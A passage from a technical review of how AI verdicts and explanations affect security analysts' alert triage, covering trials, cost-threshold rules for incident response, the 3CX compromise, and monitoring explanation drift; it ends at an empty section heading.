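An agent that judged half of all attacks harmless would score the same as one that judged none harmless, as long as their flags were equally good.

Microsoft sells the agent and employs Bono, so it had an interest in a good result. The published results still include a finding that counts against showing analysts the agent's clearances. Bono also used this finding to support the product's design, which already closes cleared emails without showing them to anyone.

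Some details of the design could have affected the results. Analysts who finished in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on their combined rank for speed and accuracy, which gave them a reason to accept verdicts quickly. They got four accuracy points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, which may be why the control group called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious. Bono also excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, and reports that this didn't change the overall findings.

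### What closing cleared emails unread would miss

Bono argues for closing cleared emails on the grounds that analysts mostly agree with the agent about them, so reading them takes a lot of time and adds little protection. The trial's figures can be used to test this argument.

Take 1,000 reported emails, of which 119 are malicious, about the same share as in Microsoft's sample. Suppose the agent catches 80% of the malicious emails and 80% of its flags are correct. It flags 95 malicious emails and 24 harmless ones. It clears the other 24 malicious emails, along with 857 harmless ones. The trial's miss rates then give:

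- **Unaided analysts:** 95 × 0.18 + 24 × 0.17 = about 21 missed
- **Assisted analysts who read everything:** 95 × 0.12 + 24 × 0.46 = about 22 missed
- **Cleared emails closed unread:** 95 × 0.12 + 24 = about 35 missed

The same method gives the false alarms, and the average reading times give a rough estimate of the hours. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes. Five emails at 2.8 and 20 at 1.8 make 50, close to the reported total of 50.5 for the queue.)

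| Way of working | Attacks missed | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided analysts read everything | 21 | 311 | 39 |
| Assisted analysts read everything | 22 | 133 | 32 |
| Cleared emails closed unread | 35 | 13 | About 6 |

On these figures, reading the cleared emails protects the organisation, because analysts catch attacks they would miss if they closed the emails unread. They accepted 46% of the wrong clearances and caught the other 54%, or about 13 of the 24 attacks. Allowing for the small sample, the number could be between 10 and 16.

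Bono also reports no statistically significant fall in the share of attacks caught when cleared emails are closed unread and the agent catches 80%. That share was 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for analysts' experience, the estimated fall was 4 points, which is more than the 3 points Bono gives as an example of an acceptable change. A small trial can easily fail to detect a real difference. Using the control group's 79% would give 25 missed attacks instead of 21, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

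The argument about time is much stronger. Assisted analysts would need about 26 more hours to read the cleared emails, or two hours for each extra attack they caught. They would also raise 120 more false alarms, about nine for each extra attack. By Bono's productivity figures, unaided analysts would find only about 17 attacks in the time that assisted analysts take to find 84 in the short queue. A SOC with only a few hours a week for reported emails would therefore catch far more attacks by closing the cleared ones, although a SOC that currently reads every email would catch fewer.

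The answer also depends on how many attacks the agent catches. If analysts close cleared emails without reading them, they miss more attacks than unaided analysts do unless the agent catches at least 93% of attacks. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested caught between 30% and 97%, though on a different task.

The calculation assumes that analysts would respond to real mistakes as they did to planted ones. A real agent would probably fail on harder emails, which might fool analysts too, so analysts reading the cleared emails could catch fewer than 13. But they might catch more if they read these emails without seeing the agent's verdict. If their miss rate fell from 46% to the control group's 17%, the total missed would be about 15. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and analysts might guess that the agent has cleared any email without a flag.

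### Explanation styles and analysts' preferences

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, by Mona Rajhans of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. One of the styles, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar, and participants could open a written rationale beneath it.

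| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Participants decided fastest with written rationales but were more accurate with counterfactuals, which took more effort. The difference between counterfactuals and the hybrid style was not statistically significant. Rajhans noticed that some novices accepted written rationales uncritically, yet the paper's guidelines recommend them for junior analysts. A SOC should be wary of that advice, since junior analysts do most of the triage.

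The experiment can't measure over-reliance, because Rajhans didn't report separate results for wrong AI recommendations or include a group without explanations. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted.

The ranking of the styles is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The F statistic measures the variation between styles relative to chance variation. If the 96 decisions behind each accuracy figure were independent, differences of this size would give an F statistic of about 3, but the paper reports 18.42. Rajhans does advise caution because the sample is small.

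Interviews and surveys show what analysts want, which may differ from what helps them. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022, before language models were common in SOCs (*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, 2023). Most expected explanations to help. Fifteen liked the idea of highlighting important features, and 16 wanted to see similar past cases. But some feared that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. Microsoft's trial later found this effect when the system wrongly called an alert harmless and gave a plausible reason. One interviewee knew of nobody who acted on an alert without investigating first, but analysts may not think of closing an alert as acting on it.

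*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. During triage, analysts wanted a short summary, the suspicious indicators and the next step, and few mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions. They would also accept less accurate systems when the explanations seemed relevant and cited evidence. One analyst said extra information that was "60%" accurate could still save time, because analysts would learn from experience when to believe it.

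To learn this, analysts have to find out which outputs were wrong. An analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may never find out, so analysts would mostly learn from the mistakes that someone notices. Their willingness to accept lower accuracy is therefore a cause for concern as well as a preference, especially if the language model's reasons seem relevant because it writes well.

Rastogi and colleagues also drew a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They produced it by converting interview comments into trust scores, so the curve is a hypothesis about behaviour. They recruited partly through participants' contacts, which may have favoured well-connected analysts. In a small pilot, their adaptive explanations reduced average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and increased how often analysts' trust matched the model's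 confidence from 64% to 82% of the time. This closer match helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether the model is right.

Giving analysts easy access to the evidence looks more promising than improving the prose of explanations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation. With an explanation, the fall was smaller, from 82.8% to 76.9%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. Warren likewise found that people consulted the evidence less when they had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. When a wrong verdict comes with a plausible explanation, they don't have that reason to check the evidence.

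### When analysts stop believing explanations

Analysts can also trust explanations too little. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts about language models from Reddit security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of 58 opinions about reliability, 55 were negative. One person had invented a name for a piece of malware, and the model described it as if it were real. The person wrote that they no longer trusted any of its output. Others complained of fabricated evidence and of answers that changed unpredictably.

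A few practitioners complained that checking and correcting the output created extra work. One wrote that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting a language model's behaviour as dealing with incidents. In 20 posts, people described trials of tools that their organisations then rejected, mainly because of poor performance and high cost.

Some people who had bad experiences with the technology didn't reject it. Among posts about active use, 28% mentioned writing scripts and queries and 26% mentioned reports, compared with 18% for triage and incident response. Analysts can check a script by running it, so they may be shifting their use of language models to tasks where mistakes are easier to find. This would fit earlier research, cited by Liu and Gao, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task.

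Forum posts can't show how often analysts reject correct verdicts. Nath and colleagues couldn't verify who wrote the posts, and people with strong opinions may be more likely to write them. The newest posts are also more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who were not analysts discussed reasoning questions with assistants that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Their reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up following a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

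An analyst in a SOC who escalates a false alarm usually hears about it from a colleague, but one who closes an alert about a real attack may hear nothing for months. Analysts could therefore learn to distrust an agent's warnings while continuing to trust its clearances, the combination that would lead to the most missed attacks. No experiment has yet tested whether this happens in a SOC.

Contradictions in an explanation can make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures given with it came to about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. None of the explanations for right answers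 contradicted themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions also lead people to reject correct answers.

Fan and colleagues' comparison showed that five methods can explain the same correct verdict in five different ways, which matters for SOCs that display several explanations. An analyst who sees scores of +0.1 and −0.1 for the same feature might dismiss a real attack, check the raw event or ignore both scores. Researchers have measured how often explanation methods disagree, but none of the studies here measured what analysts then decide. There is also no good evidence on how long analysts stay sceptical after catching a fabricated explanation, or whether they also stop trusting other tools.

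Attempts to reduce over-reliance can also go too far. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying an AI's recommendation may lead experienced analysts to under-rely on it, and instead presents evidence for and against each type of attack without giving a verdict. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested showing users arguments against the AI's recommendation. Showing these arguments only when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting users with high trust did worse than when they saw none.

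### A test protocol

A SOC can run its own version of Microsoft's trial, with an extra group to separate the effect of the reason from that of the verdict. The first question is how many decisions it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the miss rate from p₁ to p₂, each condition needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 17% to 46% requires 37 decisions per condition. Decisions by the same analyst tend to resemble each other, which might increase the number needed by 30%, to 48. Twelve analysts could provide 48 decisions per condition if each judged four wrongly cleared attacks in each. Detecting a rise from 17% to 27% would take about 265 decisions per condition before that adjustment, which is more than most SOCs could collect unless several of them pooled their results.

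1. **Collect old alerts with known outcomes.** Two experienced people should confirm each outcome. Use replayed copies, so that a planted verdict can't close a live alert. Include attacks that the AI system really missed, with its original reasons.
2. **Plant mistakes in both directions.** Write a plausible reason for each wrong verdict, and have someone else check that the analyst could discover the mistake from the available evidence. Keep mistakes rare. If one clearance in 20 is wrong, four wrong clearances require 80 cleared alerts. With 20 flagged alerts as well, at two minutes each, one condition takes an analyst a little over three hours.
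3. **Compare three conditions:** no AI output, the verdict alone, and the verdict with its reason. Every analyst should work in all three, in varied order, but see each alert only once. Rotate the alerts between conditions and keep their position in the queue the same.
4. **Reproduce normal working conditions.** Use the usual screen and time pressure, and give no feedback until the end. Tell analysts beforehand that some verdicts will be wrong, without saying which, and promise not to use the results to assess them individually.
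5. **Record what analysts do.** Log each decision, the time it took and whether the analyst opened the raw evidence. Ask about trust only afterwards, and report the answers separately.
6. **Report each type of verdict separately.** Give the rates of missed attacks and false alarms for right and wrong verdicts, with their margins of error. The difference between the verdict alone and the verdict with its reason is the effect of the explanation.
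7. **Test for loss of trust in a later session.** Show half the analysts an explanation that cites a nonexistent log entry, or two that contradict each other. Then count how many correct verdicts each half rejects over the next 50 alerts, and again a week later.

The team should decide in advance what increase in missed attacks it would accept. With 48 decisions per condition, even a result of no difference has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a test this small can reveal a serious problem but can't establish that the explanations are safe. Miss rates could also be higher in daily work than in the test, because analysts may be more careful when they know they are being tested and when attacks are much more common than in a live queue.

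## Deciding what an explanation may trigger in incident response

An experiment like Microsoft's ends when the analyst closes or escalates the alert. In a real incident, other people rely on that decision and the reason recorded for it, often without going back to the evidence.

### How a wrong explanation spreads

Suppose malware on an accounting workstation is stealing files, and the attacker also has a clerk's password. The first alert arrives in the morning with an explanation that describes the activity as a scheduled backup. An analyst closes the alert, which gives the attacker six more hours.

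In the afternoon, a tier-2 analyst receives a second alert. The explanation attributes it to the volume and timing of the traffic, but the model relied on the destination being new. The analyst therefore searches for other machines that send a lot of data at regular intervals. The search finds three servers running genuine backups and misses an infected laptop that sends a few kilobytes to the same new domain.

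The explanation also affects containment. If the team thinks a single program is uploading files, isolating the workstation seems sufficient, but the stolen password still works from anywhere. Isolating the three servers as well would leave the organisation without backups during an attack.

At the end of the shift, someone writes "data theft from one machine, contained at 18:10". The note leaves out the source of the explanation and the fact that nobody searched for the domain on other machines. The next shift treats the note as fact, and a manager copies it into a report to the regulator. Deadlines encourage this copying, since EU data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. But the law allows the organisation to supply details in stages, so the first report can describe the scope as provisional.

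A SOC can limit the damage from a wrong explanation by recording the source of each statement in a handover note, such as a log record, a named person's inference or a machine-written rationale. The team can then find and correct every search, containment decision and report that relied on the explanation, as well as the original ticket.

### The cost threshold

Whether to act depends on the probability of an attack and the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability, a the cost of acting on harmless activity, and m the cost of failing to act on an attack. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and not acting has an expected cost of pm. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)a < pm, which rearranges to

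p > a / (a + m)

Suppose wrongly isolating a workstation does 5 units of harm and leaving an infected one connected does 95. The threshold is 5/(5 + 95) = 0.05, so the team should isolate the machine if the chance that it is infected is above 5%. Just above that threshold, about 19 out of 20 isolated machines would be uninfected, but isolating them all would still do less expected harm than leaving them connected.

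Each action has its own threshold. If one unit is 48 minutes of staff time, wrongly isolating the workstation wastes four hours of the clerk's time, or 5 units. Escalating a false alarm might take a tier-2 analyst 24 minutes, or 0.5 units, which gives a threshold of about 0.5%. Wrongly cutting off the payroll server might waste 60 units, which raises the threshold to 39%.

The cost of a missed attack is usually a guess, so it is worth trying several values. Doubling the estimate to 190 lowers the threshold for isolating the workstation to 2.6%, and halving it raises the threshold to 9.5%. The threshold is also 9.5% if isolation would prevent only half the damage, perhaps because many of the files are already gone. If the chance of an attack is 30%, the team should isolate the workstation in all these cases and doesn't need a more precise estimate of the cost.

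The formula requires a real probability, and a model's score may not be one. Suppose engineers calibrated the workstation model on data in which half the events were attacks, but only 1% of the alerts in the SOC's queue are. A score of 0.91 means odds of about 10 to 1 in the calibration data. Multiplying by 0.01/0.99 to adjust for the rarer attacks gives odds of about 0.10, or a probability of 9%. This assumes that attacks look the same in the calibration data as in the queue, and that harmless events do too. A 9% probability is enough to isolate the workstation but not the payroll server.

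### Why a convincing reason isn't enough

The threshold depends only on costs, so a well-written reason can't change it. A reason can change the probability, but only as much as Bayes' rule allows:

odds after = odds before × P(reason | attack) / P(reason | harmless)

If the language model would produce an equally convincing account of data theft for a harmless backup, the fraction is 1 and the odds of theft stay the same. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study, for example, rated justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones.

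Suppose the calibrated probability for the workstation is 4%, and the rationale describes large transfers at fixed intervals to a new domain. The model has already used this evidence to produce its score. An analyst who counts it again might be persuaded to isolate the machine, even though the probability is still 4%, which is below the threshold.

Suppose the analyst checks IT's list of approved backup services and doesn't find the domain. Assume also that a backup is the only harmless possibility, that the list covers 90% of genuine backups, and that the attacker's domain is never on it. The domain would then be missing from the list in every attack but in only 10% of genuine backups, so a missing entry is ten times as likely in an attack. This raises the probability of an attack from 4% to 29%, and the analyst should isolate the workstation. The analyst knew what to look up because of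 the rationale, but only the result of the check justified isolating the workstation.

An explanation can also provide evidence about the model. If it shows that the score came almost entirely from a known shortcut, and a deletion test confirms this, the analyst should give the score less weight. The analyst still needs other evidence before closing the alert, because a model can flag a real attack for a bad reason.

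### Two studies of rules for acting on alerts

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* applied the cost threshold to the UNSW-NB15 intrusion dataset. The researchers assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. They compared three displays, with a fixed rule replacing the analyst in each case. The first display showed only a verdict, and its rule escalated at a score of 0.5. The second showed the raw score, and the researchers assumed analysts would wait for 0.7. The third showed a calibrated probability and recommended escalating at 0.09.

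| Model | Escalate at | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 0.09, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 0.09, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

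The lower threshold greatly reduced missed attacks but produced 50% to 57% more false alarms than the 0.5 rule. The researchers also conclude that a misleading confidence display substantially increases missed attacks. The logistic regression did show a substantial increase, but the random forest missed only 109 more attacks at 0.7 than at 0.5, and its total cost fell slightly.

The study can't show how a display affects analysts because no analysts took part, though it sets out a protocol for future work with 40 participants. The third condition changed both the calibration and the threshold, so their effects can't be separated. An extra safety rule required escalation of any alert with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, but it changed nothing because those alerts were already above the 0.09 threshold.

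A SOC that adopts such a low threshold also needs enough people to read the extra alerts. When the queue is full, each false alarm takes time to read and delays another alert that might be real, so the threshold should be higher.

*Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used explanations to change the alert rules themselves. SHAP and LIME showed that a random forest, also trained on UNSW-NB15, relied heavily on traffic volume and connection duration. The researchers then adjusted thresholds and alert rules for patterns such as high-volume connections, again using predefined rules in place of analysts. They report that the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events flagged as attacks, fell from 18% to 6%.

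This is weak evidence that explanations help. The paper acknowledges that it did not compare the result with ordinary threshold tuning, which might have done as well. It also did not measure recall, the share of attacks caught, before and after the change, so the new rules may have missed more attacks. The 18% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's precision of 94.8% and recall of 96.1%, which imply a false-positive rate of about 3% on data where 35% of events are attacks.

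Relaxing the rules for high-volume traffic could also be dangerous, because the infected workstation in accounts sends a lot of data and might be exempted along with genuine backups. SHAP can show that volume raised a score, but only by checking the outcomes of past alerts can a team learn whether high-volume alerts are usually false. Before adopting such a rule, the team should tune the alert threshold on the same data without using explanations, then compare how many attacks each approach misses at the same number of false alarms.

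### Rules for each action

The thresholds below use the example costs, and each SOC would have to set its own thresholds. Evidence counts as independent if it could be right when the model is wrong. A second run of the same agent, another explanation method or a summary of the same alert doesn't qualify.

| Action | Act when the chance of attack is | Independent evidence | Who may approve it | How to reverse it |
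|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrich: look up more records | Any level | None | Software, with read-only access | Nothing to undo, but uploading a file to a public scanner can't be undone |
| Escalate | Above 0.5% | None | Software or a tier-1 analyst | A tier-2 analyst closes the alert |
| Isolate a workstation | Above 5% | One record the model did not use, such as the process that opened the connection | A tier-2 analyst, or software for machines agreed in advance | Reconnect it after a check; someone must review the isolation within four hours |
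| Isolate an important server | Above 39% | Two records from different systems | The incident lead and the server's owner | Follow a recovery plan that the team has already rehearsed |
| Close | Below 0.5% | Positive evidence of a harmless cause, from a source the attacker can't edit | A tier-1 analyst, or software for alert types that have passed a test | Reopen the alert if a related one arrives, using the saved evidence |

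The evidence requirements guard against a badly calibrated score. But if a file server is encrypting itself, waiting for a second record could do more damage than isolating the server by mistake. The incident lead should be able to waive the requirement, as long as somebody records the reason and looks for the missing evidence immediately afterwards.

Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it because closing may be final. In the earlier proxy log example, finding no malicious connections in a working log still left a 1.2% chance of attack, which is above the 0.5% limit for closing. Before closing the alert, the analyst would also need to find the destination on IT's list of backup services or get equally informative evidence.

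An exception that makes a tool ignore a program effectively closes all future alerts about that program. It should therefore require at least as much evidence as closing a single alert, and it should have an expiry date.

### Closing alerts automatically or having people read them

Having people read an alert is worthwhile if they catch enough attacks to pay for their time and their false alarms. In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught 54% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, and called 14% of the correctly cleared ones malicious. Reading an alert for two minutes costs about 0.04 units, and the false alarms add 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07. If s is the share of cleared alerts that are really attacks, reading them is worthwhile when

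s × 0.54 × 95 > 0.11

This gives s > 0.2%, or about one attack in 470 cleared alerts. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 reported emails, one in 37 of the cleared emails was malicious, so people should read them if they have time. At the US supercomputing centre, about one network alert in 10,000 was connected with a successful attack. On these costs, automatic closing makes sense for such alerts.

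The hard part is estimating s. If a SOC examines a random sample of 1,400 alerts that the software would close and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.2% of such alerts. The reviewers should not see the software's verdict, and they need to investigate each alert properly because a quick reading misses attacks. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 230 hours, so automatic closing is worth testing only for types of alert that arrive in large numbers. Using old alerts with confirmed outcomes would reduce the work.

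Attackers can also learn which alerts the software closes and make their activity look like whatever triggers them. Having analysts review a random share of those alerts makes this riskier for the attacker.

Automatically isolating machines is in some ways easier to supervise than automatically closing alerts. People complain when they lose access to their machines, so a wrong isolation is soon noticed, unlike a wrongly closed alert.

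### The 3CX compromise

In March 2023, several security tools correctly flagged malware in a desktop business phone app made by 3CX, a company with more than 600,000 customers. Some people took the alerts for false alarms. Attackers had put two malicious libraries into the app's installer. One malicious version carried a genuine 3CX signature dated 3 March, according to *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (2023), a news report reposted by Proteus-Cyber.

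Unit 42 (2023), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the company's tool blocked the 3CX app 5,796 times between 9 and 30 March, on 1,832 systems at 127 customers. The app was trying to run shellcode, a small piece of code that attackers load into a program's memory. SentinelOne (2023), another security company, saw detections rise sharply from 22 March, and its tool quarantined the app by default. On 29 March, CrowdStrike (2023) publicly reported malicious activity from what it called a "legitimate, signed binary", and 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day.

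| Tool | When it raised alerts | Reason or label on record |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | From 9 March | An attempt to run shellcode, in the company's later account |
| SentinelOne | From 22 March | "penetration framework or shellcode" |
| ESET | Before 29 March, according to a social media post | "Win64/Agent.CFM", labelled a trojan |
| CrowdStrike | Before 29 March, according to the same post | None found for the early alerts |
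| Sophos | By 30 March; first alert unclear | "Troj/Loader-AF" |

The labels for SentinelOne, ESET and Sophos come from a post by Proteus-Cyber, which Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* quotes. The ESET and Sophos labels may date from after the public disclosure, so users might not have seen them during the first week. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any tool gave users a list of feature contributions or a written rationale.

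#### Why people doubted the alerts

Customers began asking on 3CX's forum about the alerts. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, moderators there appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company. 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later said that the company had checked the app with VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus products. 3CX got an "all clear" and concluded that the alert was false, as CRN's *3CX Attack Shows The Dangers Of ‘Alert Fatigue’ For Cybersecurity* reports.

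The outside experts whom CRN interviewed said users dismissed the alerts because of earlier false alarms. Greg Notch of the security company Expel said that many users had seen their tools flag legitimate software before and expected to find 3CX on their machines, so they assumed the tool was wrong. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute added that experience can mislead defenders by teaching them that the tools are usually wrong. These interpretations are plausible, but they don't come from a survey of those users.

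The record doesn't show that poor explanations caused the delay, or that better ones would have prevented it. SentinelOne's short label was broadly right, but some people still disbelieved the alert. Even a tool's maker could struggle to explain its verdict. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the company's researchers needed almost a day to work out what its AI had detected. That account is promotional, and it mentions customers who overrode the block and "learned painful lessons" without saying how many there were or what happened to them.

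#### What the rules would have required

The reassuring evidence was weaker than it looked. A signature identifies who signed a file, but it can't rule out malware that attackers added before signing. A clear result from VirusTotal is also weak evidence against new malware. If 99% of clean files and 90% of new malicious files got a clear result, that result would lower a 30% chance of attack only to 28%.

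Quiet behaviour after installation wasn't reassuring either, because Unit 42 found that the malware waited between one and four weeks before contacting its operators. Analysts would have had better evidence from comparing the app's libraries with those in the previous version, or from similar alerts from other companies' tools.

Blocking the app was also disruptive. One customer complained to Palo Alto Networks that its call centre had been unable to make or receive calls for a day. For that customer, the harm from a mistaken block might have been closer to 60 units than 5, which would put the threshold for blocking at 39%. A customer who could switch to 3CX's web version, which 3CX recommended once it had confirmed the compromise, would have faced less disruption and could have blocked the desktop app on much weaker evidence.

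Elastic, another security company, warned its customers not to create exceptions for these alerts. 3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where its staff pass reports on to the company whose tool raised the alert. This gives customers more help than they had in 2023, but somebody still has to inspect the flagged software.

### What to keep for a later investigation

After an incident, investigators need to know what the analyst saw, and whether the model would produce the same explanation again. A screenshot answers only the first question. The SOC should save the following when it generates the explanation:

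| Record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The raw event and the feature values calculated from it | Later software may calculate the features differently |
| The model file, its hash and the alert threshold | Retraining can change the explanation |
| The explanation method, software version, settings, random seed and baseline or background data | Each of these can change the attributions |
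| The explanation as displayed, including any grouping or rounding | The analyst may not have seen the full figures |
| For a language model: its name, version and settings, the full instructions and input, and the complete output | A supplier may withdraw the model, and a repeated run may differ |
| Every search, with its time, its results and the number of records examined | An empty result may mean that the log was missing |
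| Copies of outside information, such as a domain's reputation or IT's backup list | These sources change after an attack becomes known |
| Each decision, who approved it, what evidence they opened and how they reversed it | Investigators can trace which actions relied on the explanation |
| Later corrections, added without deleting the original | Investigators can see what the team believed at the time |

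For attributions, the team can test these records by regenerating an old ticket's explanation on a separate machine. Only the saved output reliably shows what the analyst read in a written rationale.

A SOC should store the records where an attacker on the network can't alter them, and limit access because they may contain personal data. It should also keep them long enough to have them when an attack is publicly disclosed. Palo Alto Networks' tool blocked the 3CX app 20 days before the public disclosure, so a SOC that deleted such records after two weeks would have lost the earliest ones.

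Containment can also leave analysts without evidence. Unit 42 could not obtain the next stage of the 3CX malware because the tool had blocked the code that would have fetched it. Blocking it was the right choice, since letting the malware run would have put customers at risk. But a team that has isolated a workstation can usually copy its memory before switching it off or cleaning it, and that copy may be the only way to check whether the original explanation was right.

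## Monitoring explanations after deployment

A test before release covers one model, one explanation method and the alerts available at the time. All three will change, and the test result will then describe a system that the SOC no longer runs. Alerts change when attackers switch tactics or new office software alters ordinary traffic. Engineers retrain the model, or a supplier replaces it. An update to the explanation software may change a default setting without anyone noticing.

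### How quickly detectors and explanations age

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained detectors on apps from the first two years and tested them on later ones. These are the results for LightGBM, a model built from boosted decision trees:

| Test apps | F1 score | Malware missed | False alarm rate |
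|---|---|---|---|
| Last month of 2013 and of 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false alarm rate halved while the detector began to miss most malware, so a SOC that judged the detector by analysts' complaints would have thought it was improving. Detection also fell suddenly. The spread between years implies that the detector missed less than 30% of malware in 2016 and more than 70% in 2017, so a yearly test could have revealed the drop months too late.

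Haque and colleagues also used Kernel SHAP to explain a neural network's classifications of 100 apps from each month. They compared each month's 100 most important features with the next month's. The Jaccard distance between the two lists was usually close to 0.9, meaning that they shared only about 18 features. On API Graph, an older Android dataset that ends in 2018, the lists were more alike.

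It isn't clear how much of this came from changes in malware. Each month had different apps and different background data, and Kernel SHAP's random sampling adds noise. The paper includes no comparison between two samples of apps from the same month. If those also shared only 18 features, the result would reflect noise. It is also unclear whether the network stayed the same throughout.

### Finding out what changed

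To separate changes in the data, the model and the explanation method, engineers hold two of them fixed and vary the third. Suppose regular timing contributed an average of +0.27 to alerts like the accounts workstation's last quarter, and +0.12 this quarter. In between, the SOC retrained the model and updated its SHAP software. The engineers rerun the combinations:

| Alerts | Model | Explanation method | Average contribution of timing |
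|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | +0.27 |
| Old | Old | New | +0.26 |
| Old | New | Old | +0.25 |
| New | Old | Old | +0.14 |
| New | New | New | +0.12 |

The new alerts alone account for a fall of 0.13, the new model for 0.02 and the new method for 0.01. These add up to 0.16, not the total fall of 0.15, because the changes affect one another. The alerts may have changed because malware started connecting at irregular intervals, or because the queue contains more alerts of a different kind. Going back to the old model would barely change the explanations.

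The software that turns raw events into features needs the same check. If a sensor starts counting kilobytes instead of bytes, every explanation may change even though the network hasn't. Engineers can detect this by running saved raw events through the old and new versions of the software.

A supplier may withdraw the old model before anyone can run it on new alerts, so the SOC should ask for a period in which both versions are available. Otherwise it can only compare the new version's output with the output it saved from the old one. For a language model, engineers also have to keep the instructions and search results fixed, and run each alert several times, because the wording varies between runs even when the model is the same.

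### Checking an update against reference alerts

The 200 old alerts that engineers regenerate to detect tampering can also serve as a reference set. It should contain confirmed attacks and confirmed harmless events of each common type, including some the model got wrong. The original alerts stay in the set permanently, and new kinds of attack go into a separate group so results remain comparable.

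After each update, the engineers recompute the explanations and compare them with those of the last approved version. They should also compare them with those of the first approved version, since small changes can add up to a large one even if no single update reaches the threshold.

As in the stability tests, the team can count the alerts on which an analyst would now look up something different first. Suppose that when engineers retrained the approved model, changing only the random seed, this happened on an average of 4% of alerts, or 8 out of 200. If each alert changes independently, the chance of 15 or more changes is

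P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 15 to 200

This is about 1.5%. With monthly updates, a threshold of 15 would produce a false trigger about once every five and a half years.

In practice, similar alerts tend to change together. If this raises the standard deviation from 2.8 to 5.5, the false trigger rate rises to roughly 12%, or more than one false trigger a year. A threshold of 21 would lower the rate to about 1%, but the team would miss smaller real changes. The team can estimate its own standard deviation from the seed-only retrainings. If an update wasn't supposed to change the model or the method, any difference beyond rounding should count.

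A trigger should only start an investigation. What the engineers find decides whether to roll back:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The new model misses more of the reference attacks | Roll back the model |
| The new model relies on a shortcut, and a deletion test confirms it | Roll back the model |
| Scores are the same, but the explanations changed | Roll back the explanation software |
| The new model detects attacks well, but its explanations fail the faithfulness test | Keep the model and hide the explanations until someone fixes them |
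| Both versions do badly on new alerts | Don't roll back; label recent alerts, retrain, and have people read what the software would have closed |
| The supplier has withdrawn the old version | Stop automatic closing and hide written rationales until the new version passes the release tests |

A rollback should restore the approved model, alert threshold, baseline and explanation settings together, unless the team has tested the new combination.

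### Monitoring live alerts

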